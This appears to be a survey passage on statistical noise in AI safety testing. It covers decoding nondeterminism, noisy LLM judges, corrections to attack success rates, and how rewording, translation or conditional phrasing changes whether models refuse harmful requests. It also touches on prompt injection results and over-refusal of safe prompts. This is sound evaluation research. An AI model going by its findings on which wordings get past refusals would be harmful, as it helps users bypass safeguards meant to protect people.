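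Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so five seeds at temperature 0 should give five identical answers. But Larsen found that Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same answer all five times for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%.

The differences arise because computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer kept three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real hardware keeps more digits, but the order can still change the last of them, and computing a single token's score takes a very large number of additions.

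The order changes because servers save time by processing requests in batches. *LLM-42* (2026), a paper on making model outputs repeatable, explains that the same request may share a batch with different requests on different runs, and that graphics processors split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size may change between two runs of the same prompt because the number of other people using the service has changed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies varying batch size as the largest source of such differences.

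Usually the rounding has no visible effect, because the highest-scoring token leads by a wide margin. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can reverse their order. As *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out, the rest of the text can then diverge, because the model computes every later score from different preceding text. The same can happen to a sampled answer with a fixed seed if the draw lands very close to the boundary between two tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that across thousands of fixed-seed completions from OpenAI's service, differences between outputs were rare and concentrated at a small number of positions in the text.

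Answers to the same request usually get the same label even when their text differs. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5's answers varied for 82% of requests, but their labels changed for only 9.2%, or 81 requests. For at least 9 of those 81, the five answers were identical and only the judge's label changed, probably in part because the judge ran at temperature 1.0. The temperature-0 row in the table of Larsen's results therefore combines changes in the answers with changes in the grading.

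Kadadekar (2026) found much lower rates in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*. The study deliberately varied the batch conditions while running the same prompts at temperature 0 on three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Under automated scoring, the label changed in 0.51% of the safety tests. Kadadekar then read 63 suspected changes and judged that only 17 were real, which lowered the rate to about 0.16%. Most of the others were refusals in different words that the scorer had misread. Only one person did this review, so the corrected rate is rough.

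In a larger test of 15 models, also scored automatically, flip rates ranged from 0 to 2.39%. Models whose wording changed more often between batches also had more label flips. In total, 159 labels changed from compliance to refusal and 81 changed the other way, so about two-thirds of the changes cancelled out in the average.

Several differences between the studies could explain the gap between 0.16% and Larsen's 5–12%. Larsen counted any change across five answers, used three labels and tested larger models, while Kadadekar compared answers across batch conditions and checked the changes by hand. Both studies indicate that a test at temperature 0 can give different labels on different days, but neither establishes how often this happens on any particular system.

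Some software can now remove this source of variation by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Kadadekar reran 55 suspected flips from the small models with and without this option. Without it, 22 labels changed, but no labels or text changed when it was on. Testers need control of the server to use the option, so outsiders can't use it when they test a company's model over the internet.

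### Larger models and models that reason first

A larger model's refusals can be less stable than a smaller model's. On the hardest set of prompts that Howard and colleagues used, Qwen 3.8 with 27 billion parameters kept 84.0% of its greedy refusals at temperature 2.0, while the older Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion kept 93.0%. The models differ in more than size, so this doesn't show that size caused the difference.

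Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which adds hundreds or thousands of random draws. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether these draws make it harder to predict whether a model refuses, using four open reasoning models with up to 20 billion parameters. For each prompt, they generated eight chains of reasoning and cut each one off at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From each cut, they had the model produce eight final answers and calculated the share of refusals, *q*.

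The measure of disagreement was 4*q*(1 − *q*), averaged over the chains. It is 0 if all eight answers agree, and would average 0.875 if each answer were a coin flip. After only 20% of the reasoning, it was already below 0.2 on every model. A value of 0.2 is about what we would expect if 6% of the answers from each cut disagreed with the rest. The remaining 80% of the reasoning rarely changed the outcome, even when the text seemed to weigh both sides.

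Two fresh runs could still disagree fairly often, because they might take different paths in the first 20%. Ri and colleagues also trained a classifier on the model's internal state at the first reasoning token. Its accuracy, averaged over refusals and compliances, was between 76% and 88%, so the decision was largely but not fully predictable by then. The first token itself predicted almost nothing. In these models, an early word like "Okay" may therefore be less predictive than in models that answer straight away.

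These studies tested models with at most 27 billion parameters, and none reports flip rates for the leading commercial models. But Anthropic's prompt injection results show that those models vary between attempts. Success rates rose with repeated tries, which couldn't happen if each scenario always had the same outcome.

Testers often can't choose the temperature for models that reason before answering. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the test then covers a different mode from the one many users get.

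Services also differ in how they handle an unsupported temperature setting. According to LiteLLM, whose software connects developers to many companies' models, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error if a request sets a temperature other than the default. OpenRouter, which sells access to many models through one service, ignores the setting for Claude Opus 4.7. A tester who requests temperature 0 for that model through OpenRouter receives ordinary sampled answers without warning. If the published method lists "temperature 0", readers will assume the results vary much less than they do.

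### What a test at temperature 0 measures

Where temperature 0 works, it makes a test cheaper and easier to repeat. Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate was 5.1% at temperature 0 and 23.6% at 1.0. When a tester compares two framings, less random variation means fewer of the differences in answers will come from sampling.

However, greedy decoding turns probabilities into all-or-nothing outcomes. In the earlier example, "Sorry" has a score of 2 and "Okay" has a score of 1. If a tearful plea raises the score for "Okay" to 1.8, the chance of "Okay" at temperature 1.0 rises from 27% to 45%. At temperature 0, the answer still opens with "Sorry", so the measured effect is zero. If a slightly more desperate plea raises the score to 2.2, the chance of "Okay" at temperature 1.0 rises only another 10 points, to 55%, but at temperature 0 it jumps from 0 to 100%.

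A test with hundreds of requests smooths out these jumps because some requests are closer to the tipping point than others. Its success rate then counts the requests that a framing pushes past that point. If fear makes many requests somewhat more likely to succeed but pushes few of them past it, a test at temperature 0 will understate what frightened users get at higher temperatures. It can also overstate the effect, since a framing that raises many requests' chance of success from 45% to 55% would look like a complete success at temperature 0.

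Greedy decoding doesn't necessarily give a model's most common verdict either. Suppose "Okay" has a probability of 40% and three ways to begin a refusal have 20% each. At a temperature of 1.0, the model refuses 60% of the time. At temperature 0, it always picks "Okay", the most likely token, and complies. The opposite can happen if nearly all refusals start alike, as Qwen 2.5's did, while compliant answers begin in many ways. Greedy decoding would then favour refusal, and the test would make the model look safer than it is at ordinary settings.

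A tester who wants to describe deployed behaviour has to use the deployed temperature and sample each prompt several times. The tester can also report the attack success rate at temperature 0, which is more repeatable and can be used, for example, to check whether an update has changed the model's most likely answer to a particular request.

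## Random error in the judge

The attack success rate can change between runs even if a tester reuses a model's saved answers, because the judge is often a language model too. It receives the request and the answer and generates a verdict such as "complied" or "refused", and the software samples that verdict like any other text. Larsen's judge, for example, sometimes gave different labels to identical answers.

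### How one answer gets two labels

Suppose the judge computes a score for "complied" and another for "refused". If one verdict leads by 3 points, the judge has about a 5% chance of picking the other at a temperature of 1.0 and a 0.2% chance at 0.5. If the scores are equal, each verdict has a 50% chance at both temperatures. An outright insult would probably produce a large lead, while "You're a lovable goof, and I hope next week is better" might produce almost none, so most of the noise comes from borderline answers. Emotional requests could produce more borderline answers, since a model may console the user, decline the request and still give away part of what they wanted.

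Let *q* be the probability that the judge labels an answer as compliance. On average, the measured rate is the mean of *q* over the answers. Suppose 10 of 100 answers have a *q* of 50% and the judge always labels each of the rest the same way. Each time the judge grades these answers, the measured rate will typically differ from its average by about 1.6 percentage points. If this is true of both models in the earlier comparison, where A complied with 10 of 100 requests and B with 5, grading alone gives the five-point gap a typical error of about 2.2 points.

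Testers may not realise that their judge is sampling its verdicts. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, an open-source safety-testing program from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The program called its judge without specifying a temperature or seed, so the judge ran at the provider's default temperature of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, disagreement reached about 50% on the worst items, which a single run would not have shown.

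Setting the temperature to 0 reduced these flips but did not eliminate them. Tamba made 690 calls to models from two providers, and verdicts on 1 or 2 of 7 borderline items still changed even when the software could pick only the highest-scoring token. Because all seven items were borderline, the share of flips in a whole test set would probably be much lower. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), which had models choose the safer of two answers, also found that verdicts changed at temperature 0 when the two answers were nearly tied.

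### How the judge's errors enter the rate

Random mistakes by the judge don't necessarily cancel out, because refusals usually far outnumber compliant answers. Suppose a model complies with 2% of requests, and the judge catches 90% of the compliant answers but mislabels 3% of the refusals. Out of 10,000 answers, the judge correctly identifies 180 of the 200 compliant ones but also counts 294 of the 9,800 refusals as compliant. The measured rate is therefore 4.7%, and 62% of the apparent successes are refusals.

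Adding these two groups of answers gives the formula for a judge's bias from earlier. With *α* for the true rate of compliance, TPR (the true positive rate) for the share of compliant answers that the judge catches, and FPR (the false positive rate) for the share of refusals that it mislabels, it becomes

expected ASR = TPR · *α* + FPR · (1 − *α*).

With the numbers above, the measured rate is 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98 = 4.7%. A model that never complied would still score 3%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the measured rate is too high when the true rate *α* is below FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR) and too low when it is above. The threshold here is 23%, so this judge's measured rate would be too high for most well-trained models and too low for a strong attack.

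TPR is the average of *q* over compliant answers, and FPR is the average over refusals. An FPR of 3% could mean that every refusal has a 3% chance of a wrong label, or that the judge always mislabels the same 3% of refusals. The expected rate is 4.7% either way, but repeating the verdicts can correct only the random mistakes.

### Ten harmful verdicts in a row

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of Qualcomm, proposed a stricter count for noisy judges. They had the judge give up to ten verdicts and counted a success only if all were "harmful", which applies the all-of-*k* rule to verdicts instead of answers. They tested 11 combinations of attack, target model and judge. The targets were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the judges were two sizes of Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier.

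With the judge at a temperature of 0.5, requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered attack success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points, in one case from 96% to 80%. At temperature 0, the rate was the same for one verdict and for ten, which shows that the drops came from the judge's sampling. The effect was larger at temperature 1.0, where one attack's success rate under the ten-verdict rule was 32%, compared with 86% at temperature 0.

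Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that rates based on one verdict are inflated. However, counting only answers judged harmful ten times out of ten necessarily lowers the rate whenever the judge's verdicts on an answer vary. An answer judged harmful 90% of the time will get ten harmful verdicts in a row only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), even if it is plainly harmful and the occasional "safe" verdict is the mistake.

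The judge wouldn't have to be very erratic to produce the fall from 86% to 32%, either. If each answer behind the 86% had a 90.6% chance of a harmful verdict at temperature 1.0, about 37% of them, or 32% of all answers, would get ten in a row. With a single verdict per answer, about 78% of all answers would still count as successes. The paper's introduction describes the 54-point difference as inflation of the single-verdict rate, but the results section reports it as the drop when all ten verdicts must be harmful.

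Whether ten in a row comes closer to the truth depends on how the judge makes its mistakes. The next table gives the expected rate under two extreme assumptions about those mistakes for the earlier model, which actually complies with 2% of requests.

| How the judge errs | One verdict | Average of 11 | Majority of 11 | Ten in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every compliant answer 90% of the time and every refusal 3% of the time | 4.7% | 4.7% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
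| Always misses the same 10% of compliant answers and always flags the same 3% of refusals | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Requiring the judge to flag an answer ten times in a row removes the false alarms if its mistakes are random, but it also discards about two-thirds of the real successes. The requirement changes nothing if the mistakes are consistent. Ten is also an arbitrary choice, because the number of counted successes keeps falling as more verdicts are required, until only the answers that the judge flags every time remain.

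The size of the reported drops is also uncertain. The evaluation set is 10 prompts in the results section, but the confidence intervals in an appendix are based on 1,000. With 10 prompts, one changed label moves the rate by 10 points. In one group of results, runs of the attack with different seeds differed by as much as 50 points, which the researchers attribute partly to the small set. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same whether the researchers required one verdict or ten.

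### Fixing the judge's settings

The easiest way to reduce judge noise is to set the temperature to 0. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested 11 models as essay graders and attributed between 38% and 100% of the variance in their repeated scores to the temperature of 0.7. Setting it to 0 moved the average score by at most 9 points on a 1,000-point scale. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge graded 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of its scores for the same answer rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at 1.0, but its average scores ranked the answers about equally well at all three temperatures. Both results suggest sampling adds noise to individual grades without shifting the average much.

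How well setting the temperature to 0 reduces random error depends on who runs the judge. Monteuuis and colleagues got identical rates at temperature 0 with judges on their own hardware. They also sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial Claude models at temperature 0, and the share of exact matches was 98.5% for Haiku 4.5 but 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. Differences in wording don't necessarily change a verdict, but they show that a commercial judge may still vary.

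Some judges, like some of the models under test, don't allow a temperature of 0. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), OpenAI models graded the same homework from 23 students five times. GPT-4.1, which accepts a temperature of 0, gave 65% of the students the same score every time. GPT-5, which required a temperature of at least 1, gave only 13% the same score every time. The models differ in other ways, so temperature may not explain the whole gap.

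Setting the judge's temperature to 0 also hides near ties. If the judge gives "complied" a 51% chance, it will label the answer as compliance every time. If many consoling half-refusals score just above 50%, the judge will make the same mistake in every run, and the test will look perfectly reliable.

### Repeating the verdict

Testers can also collect several verdicts on each answer and average them. Averaging five verdicts would cut the noise in the example with ten borderline answers from 1.6 percentage points to 0.7. It would not move an expected rate of 4.7% towards the true 2%.

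A majority vote can do that if the judge's mistakes are random, as the table shows. But if the verdict is a single word, a vote over many repeats settles on the higher-scoring word, which a single run at temperature 0 would also give. Voting is therefore most useful when the tester can't set the temperature, or when the judge writes out its reasoning first and may reason differently each time.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how many votes a stable verdict can take. Two OpenAI models compared a pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks, and on average 13.6% of their verdicts went against the majority. The majority of 11 votes matched the majority of all 50 about 95% of the time on average, but for the 15 least stable tasks even 50 votes didn't reach that level. The models were comparing the quality of two good answers, and those judgments are probably harder to repeat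 than a verdict on a clear refusal. Yagubyan also shuffled which answer came first, so some of the disagreement may reflect the order. At temperature 0, the verdicts on one task still split evenly, as they would if the judge favoured whichever answer came first.

Other judges vary too little for voting to help. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) had models grade conversations against set criteria at a temperature of 1. It measured agreement with kappa statistics, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Repeated verdicts from the same model scored 0.89 to 0.97 against each other, but the models scored only 0.56 to 0.75 against human graders, because they were mostly repeating the same mistakes.

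### Correcting the rate with human labels

If testers know the judge's error rates, they can solve the earlier formula for the true rate:

*α* = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For a measured rate of 4.74%, this gives (0.0474 − 0.03) / 0.87, or 2%. In practice, people have to label some of the answers to estimate TPR and FPR, and those estimates have errors of their own. Lee and colleagues include them in the standard error of the corrected rate. With *m*₀ human-labelled refusals, *m*₁ human-labelled compliant answers and a very large test set, it is about

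√[(1 − *α*)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + *α*² · TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁] / (TPR − FPR).

In the example, 100 labels of each kind give a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, nearly as large as the 2% rate. Almost all of this error comes from the refusals, and labelling 1,000 of them would reduce it to 0.6 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that dividing by TPR − FPR makes the correction unstable when a judge flags compliant answers hardly more often than refusals.

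At such a low rate, testers could do better without the judge. If people labelled 1,000 randomly chosen answers and the testers took the share that complied, the standard error would be about 0.4 points. Lee and colleagues find that the correction has its greatest advantage when the true rate is near 50%. With an FPR of 1% instead of 3%, the correction would beat human labels alone in this example too. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) simulated tests for whether a failure rate is below a limit, and similarly found that using the judge's labels beat relying on human labels alone only if the judge was accurate enough.

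Having people check only the answers that the judge flags takes even less work. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the measured rate by the share of flagged answers that people confirm. In the example, people would confirm 38%, which gives a corrected rate of 1.8%. Checking 200 of the 474 flagged answers would give a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. The corrected rate is slightly too low because it leaves out the compliant answers that the judge missed.

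Testers can't safely reuse a correction for judge error from one model or attack on another. Schwinn and colleagues collected 6,642 human labels for answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and people rated only 1,437 of those answers harmful. Four other safety judges were, on average, little better than chance on this kind of answer, and their accuracy varied with the attack and the target model. Ordinary refusals would be easier to judge, since one judge had already flagged every answer in this set. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a milder case, in which two judges often mistook a type of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for compliance but rarely made such mistakes on other models.

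Emotional framing could change the error rates in the same way. Suppose a model complies with 2% of requests whether they are plain or emotional, but its refusals are curt for plain requests and long and consoling for emotional ones. If the judge mislabels 3% of the curt refusals and 5% of the consoling ones, the measured rates will be 4.7% and 6.7%, and emotional framing will seem to increase compliance. Schwinn and colleagues cite a finding by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant that an apologetic opening alone could shift judges' preferences by up to 98%. A tester who compares plain and emotional requests therefore needs human labels for the responses to both.

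## Changes of wording and format

Even with a flawless judge and no randomness in the answers, an attack success rate applies only to the wordings tested. A user who wants an insult might write "Call me a jerk", "Could you call me a jerk?" or "I'd like you to call me a jerk", and testers often try just one of these. In some experiments, rewording barely changed the average success rate but changed the outcome for many individual requests. In others, it changed the average by tens of percentage points.

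### Why a new wording can change the answer

Any rewording shifts a model's scores for "Sorry" and "Okay" at least slightly, which can change which one wins when the scores are close. Some wordings also make refusal more likely, or less likely, across most requests, because the model learned in training to associate refusal with features of language unrelated to harm.

In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) found that attack success rates vary with a request's grammatical form. They took 100 harmful requests phrased as commands and had a language model rewrite each one in seven other forms, including questions in different tenses, statements and conditional sentences. They then tested 16 open models and counted a request as a success if any of ten answers complied. Conditional sentences had the highest success rate on every model, between 15 and 71 percentage points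 above commands. Picking the highest of seven noisy rates exaggerates this gap, but the same form is very unlikely to rank first on all 16 models by chance. The any-of-ten rule also affects the gap's size. On Gemma 2 2B, it was 60 points over ten sampled answers and 24 with greedy decoding.

The models still seemed to recognize harm. A simple classifier, trained on a model's internal states for the commands, distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with about 70% accuracy in all eight forms. Klerings and colleagues also found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that responds to commands. When they strengthened it, the model refused every harmful request it had answered in the other forms. Strengthening random features made it refuse only 18% of those requests. Weakening the command feature made the model give harmful answers to only 8% of the commands, so its refusals depended on the harm as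 well as the grammar.

Training data may explain the association. In the data used to turn Olmo 3 into an assistant, between 81% and 87% of prompts ended in a command rather than a question. The paper tests this explanation by training a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose safety examples were all commands. Attacks on this model succeeded 0% of the time when phrased as commands and 85% of the time when phrased as conditional sentences. Varying the form of the safety examples lowered the rate for conditional sentences to 8% but raised the rate for commands to 23%, probably in part because fewer of the examples were commands. The paper reports that the worst-case rate fell from 85% to 8%, but it fell only to 23%, the new rate for commands.

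### Building a paraphrase experiment

A tester needs several wordings of each request to measure such effects. Language models write fluent paraphrases, but they may refuse to rewrite a harmful request or may soften it without flagging the change. Klerings and colleagues gave their rewriting model five attempts per request and rewrote by hand the requests it failed on. Testers can also translate a request into another language and back, since translation software doesn't refuse.

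The tester then has to check that each version still asks for the same thing. "Why do people call each other jerks?" shares most of its words with the original but doesn't request an insult. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) had a model write three versions of a text, with set limits on how far each could depart from the original. The first, the only strict paraphrase, had to keep every entity, event and action. The second could drop one of them, and the third could drop any number.

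Each wording also needs several answers. If a tester tries five wordings once each and one succeeds, that wording may always work and the others never, or every wording may work 20% of the time. With 20 answers per wording, the first case would give 20 successes for one wording and none for the rest, while the second would give about four for each, usually between one and seven. The tester can attribute a difference to wording only if it is larger than repeated sampling of one wording would produce. A formula for the variance separates the effects of wording and repeated sampling across a whole test.

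Running the original wording as many times as there are wordings controls for run-to-run variance. If every wording of every request has a 10% chance of success, trying five wordings will produce at least one success for 41% of requests, and so will five runs of the original. If the five wordings were compared with a single run of the original, rewording would seem to have exposed another 31% of the requests.

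### 370 requests in five forms

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, included this control in a test of five commercial and open models. They took 370 requests about physical harm, cybercrime, fraud and violence from HarmBench and AdvBench, another public collection. Each request appeared in its original English and in four other forms:

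- a paraphrase, made by translating the request into another language and back;
- a Chinese translation;
- an English sentence with its noun phrases in Chinese;
- an indirect or hypothetical question, written by DeepSeek-V3.

Every model answered the same texts once at temperature 0, with answers cut off at 256 tokens. A Claude model judged whether each answer refused and whether it gave useful harmful help. A person also labelled 185 of the answers, and the two agreed closely about harmful help, with a kappa of 0.86. The table gives the share of requests that received such help.

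| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Chinese | Mixed | Indirect question | At least one of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 7.3% | 13.5% | 7.3% | 8.4% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 6.2% | 4.3% | 6.2% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.2% | 15.1% | 15.1% | 10.8% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.3% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 7.3% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 13.8% | 20.0% | 19.2% | 6.8% | 25.1% |

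On average, rewording did not make the models more compliant. Averaged over the five models, the success rate was 12.4% for the original wording and 10.9% for all five forms together. Zhou and colleagues made 20 comparisons, testing each rewording against the original on each model. After correction for the number of tests, six differences were statistically significant, and five of those were decreases. The exception was GPT-4o mini in Chinese, where the label changed from safe to unsafe for 24 requests and from unsafe to safe for 2. These tests use only the requests whose label changed, typically about 26 per comparison, so they could easily have missed an effect of a few percentage points.

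The underestimate in the paper's title appears only in the last column, which applies the any-of-*k* rule to wordings. The contrast is clearest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where all four rewordings lowered the attack success rate, yet 13.0% of the requests got harmful help in at least one rewording and not in the original. For the other models, this share was between 5.4% and 9.2%. Testing only the original wording therefore gives a reasonable estimate for a user who asks once in one of these forms, but too low an estimate for a user who tries all five.

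Zhou and colleagues also show that the rate in the last column exceeds that of the worst single form by 3.3 to 12.9 points, with confidence intervals that exclude zero. This is weak evidence, because a rate for "at least one of the five" can't be lower than the rate for any one of them. Their repeated runs are more informative. Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times to GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, still at temperature 0. Nearly all of DeepSeek's repeated answers differed in their text, but none of the 370 requests changed from safe to unsafe on either model. (Larsen did see labels change at temperature 0, but used three labels and a judge that sampled its verdicts.) Rewording made 9.2% and 6.2% of requests unsafe on these two models, so chance variation in the answers to the original can't explain those results.

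However, the control didn't cover Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest effect, or the reworded requests themselves. A model that only just complies with a reworded request might refuse it on the next run. The judge's mistakes also add up across the forms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers at random, four more forms would add almost four points to the last column. The repeated runs suggest that such mistakes were rare on English answers, but the judge agreed slightly less well with the human annotator on Chinese and mixed ones.

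Zhou and colleagues give another argument that the five forms aren't merely repeated draws. If the forms had failed independently at the rates in the table, between 26% and 58% of requests would have failed at least once, far more than the observed 12–28%. But repeated draws of a single wording would also give a lower figure than this calculation whenever some requests have a higher *p* than others, so the argument doesn't distinguish the effect of wording from chance.

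The overlap between wordings helps in choosing how many to test. Testing one wording picked at random caught, on average, 53% of the requests that failed in at least one of the five. Testing two caught 73%, and testing three caught 85%. The original wording alone caught about 58%. These shares apply only to this set of five, and adding a sixth wording could expose more failing requests.

The researchers also sorted requests by whether a model refused all five forms, only some of them or none. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only some forms for 38.6% of requests, compared with 29.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.5% for DeepSeek-V3 and 15–18% for the two GPT models. These shares are larger than the changes in harmful help because an answer can be harmless without being a refusal. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't refuse 28.6% of the original requests, but it gave harmful help on only 14.9%.

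Wording sensitivity can also depend heavily on what the user wants. In an exploratory test of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) made small changes to prompts that the models had refused. The changes reversed more than 20% of refusals for some kinds of written material, such as ransomware notes, but none for working malware.

### Does the new wording still ask for the same thing?

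Zhou and colleagues had the judge compare every rewording with the original request. It found the harmful intent intact in 91.9% of paraphrases, 93.8% of Chinese translations, 94.1% of mixed sentences and 82.4% of indirect questions. The other 17.6% of indirect questions were often so abstract that a model could answer them without helping anyone do harm.

Such softened requests can bias the success rate in either direction, depending on the judge. A judge that only checks for refusals would count every answer to them as a success, which could raise the rate by up to 17.6 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues' judge instead assessed whether the answer helped with the original harmful aim. A harmless answer to a softened request then counts as safe, so the model appears more cautious under the new wording.

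The softening explains only part of the apparent protection. DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful help on 18.9% of the original requests and 6.8% of the indirect questions. If the softening had affected all kinds of request equally, it would have lowered the rate to about 15.6%, which accounts for roughly a quarter of the drop. It could account for more if it happened mostly to requests that DeepSeek-V3 would otherwise have answered.

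Klerings and colleagues found the opposite effect for similar wording, with conditional sentences raising success rates on all 16 of their models. They spot-checked their rewrites for grammar and form, which doesn't rule out softened requests, but their judge counted only harmful answers as successes. They also tested different models and allowed ten sampled answers, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

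When Zhou and colleagues discarded the rewordings that had lost the original intent, the share of requests that failed in at least one form fell from 27.8% to 25.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and stayed the same for GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. Lost intent therefore doesn't explain the main result, unless the judge missed many cases. The same model judged both intent and harm, so its mistakes on the two questions may be related.

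Filtering prompts by comprehension can introduce its own bias. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a study of translated requests, asked Gemini to restate what each prompt was requesting. Gemini recovered both parts of the request for 70.4% of 2,693 prompts. Keeping only requests that it recovered in both versions changed the study's two main estimates from 5.3 points each to 4.6 for Spanish and 6.0 for Chinese. In a pilot, the same filter roughly halved an effect on unsafe answers, from 7.2 to 3.8 points. Translation itself affects which requests pass the filter, so the remaining set is different and probably easier. The study therefore uses the filtered figures only as a check on the main result.

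### Harmless requests

Wording also affects whether models answer safe requests. Zhou and colleagues applied the same rewordings to 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a test of excessive caution. Depending on the model, 6–18% of these prompts were answered in the original wording but refused in at least one other. Among harmful requests, 5–13% got a safe response in the original wording but an unsafe one in at least one other. The two sets cover different topics, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that rewording makes refusals less predictable in both directions.

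Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, studied this on a larger scale with their ParaGuard collection. They produced five rewrites of each of 2,000 harmless requests that sound risky. Each rewrite had to score at least 0.60 on an automated measure of similar meaning, differ enough from the original in its characters, and get a mid-range risk score from a set of moderation tools. They sent the roughly 10,000 resulting prompts to nine models at temperature 0 and counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. The refusal rate ranged from 1.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 62.2% for Llama 2 13B.

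They then tried to measure how inconsistent the refusals were. For each refused prompt, their software finds the five most similar prompts that the model accepted and gives each pair the score

0.4 × token drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast.

Token drift is the difference between the model's numerical representations of the words, and probability shift is the difference between the probabilities it assigns to them. Perplexity contrast compares how predictable the two texts are to the model. The Confusion Index averages the scores over each prompt's five pairs, then over all refused prompts. The Confusion Rate is the share of refused prompts whose average is at least 0.75, and Confusion Depth is the standard deviation of the prompt averages.

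Models with nearly the same refusal rate could differ widely on these measures. Mistral 7B refused 4.65% of the prompts and Qwen 3 8B refused 4.66%, but their Confusion Rates were 40.88% and 0.40%. Anonto and colleagues conclude that Mistral's refusals contradict its treatment of similar prompts much more often than Qwen's do.

The measures don't establish that. All three parts of the score increase as the two prompts become less alike, but a contradiction is clearest when they are nearly identical. A model that refuses most prompts also has fewer accepted prompts to compare them with, so its nearest matches may be more distant and its score higher. The software searches all accepted prompts, so the closest five may include rewrites of other requests. The share of the 2,000 requests that a model accepts in one wording and refuses in another would be easier to interpret.

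Some of the more detailed results also involve few refusals. Among Mistral 7B's refusals, the Confusion Rate was 59% for low-risk rewrites close to the original (about 32 refused prompts) and 28% for riskier-sounding rewrites that shared fewer characters with it (about 18).

### A test where paraphrasing changed little

In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used paraphrases to check a test called ProtectionBench. In each of its 285 prompts, a model chooses which of two things to deal with first, such as a dog standing safely in shallow water or an e-book reader that has fallen in beside it. The test measures how often the model puts the person or animal first even though the object is at greater risk, not how often it complies with harmful requests.

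The researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash reword each prompt while keeping the facts, the numbers and the order of the options. Two other models checked each rewrite for equivalent meaning, preserved constraints, natural English and a real change of wording. The researchers dropped any rewrite that either model failed on any of these points. They sent each of the remaining 262 rewrites four times to each of four models and compared the answers with four answers to each original.

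Across the four models, the share of answers that put the person or animal first changed by between −5.6 and +2.1 percentage points, and every confidence interval included zero. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the share fell from 14.7% to 11.7%, and the interval for the change was −6.3 to +0.3 points. For Jev 1.13, the interval was −22 to +10 points. A five-point shift in at least one direction remains possible for each model.

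These results fit the small average effects that Zhou and colleagues found. In both cases, individual prompts could have changed in opposite directions and offset each other. The rewrites were also unusually conservative, since the rules allowed changes to little besides vocabulary and sentence structure.

### Answer formats

Testers also choose the format of a model's answer, such as free text, a single label or structured data. Researchers knew before 2025 that such choices affect accuracy. Zhou and colleagues cite two papers from 2024. In one, Sclar and colleagues found that performance varied widely between prompt formats with the same meaning. In the other, Mizrahi and colleagues called for testing with several prompts.

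*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested phrasing and answer format together. It asked 16 open models to label texts as polite or offensive, or to say whether one sentence followed from another, from the perspective of people such as "a Muslim person" or "a woman". A refusal of these tasks is a false refusal. The study combined three phrasings of the question with three answer formats. The model could answer freely, had to give only a label, or had to give only a label and was told that it must pick one of the options. To limit the number of prompts, the study paired each text with ten random combinations of persona and prompt, for 127,010 prompts per model.

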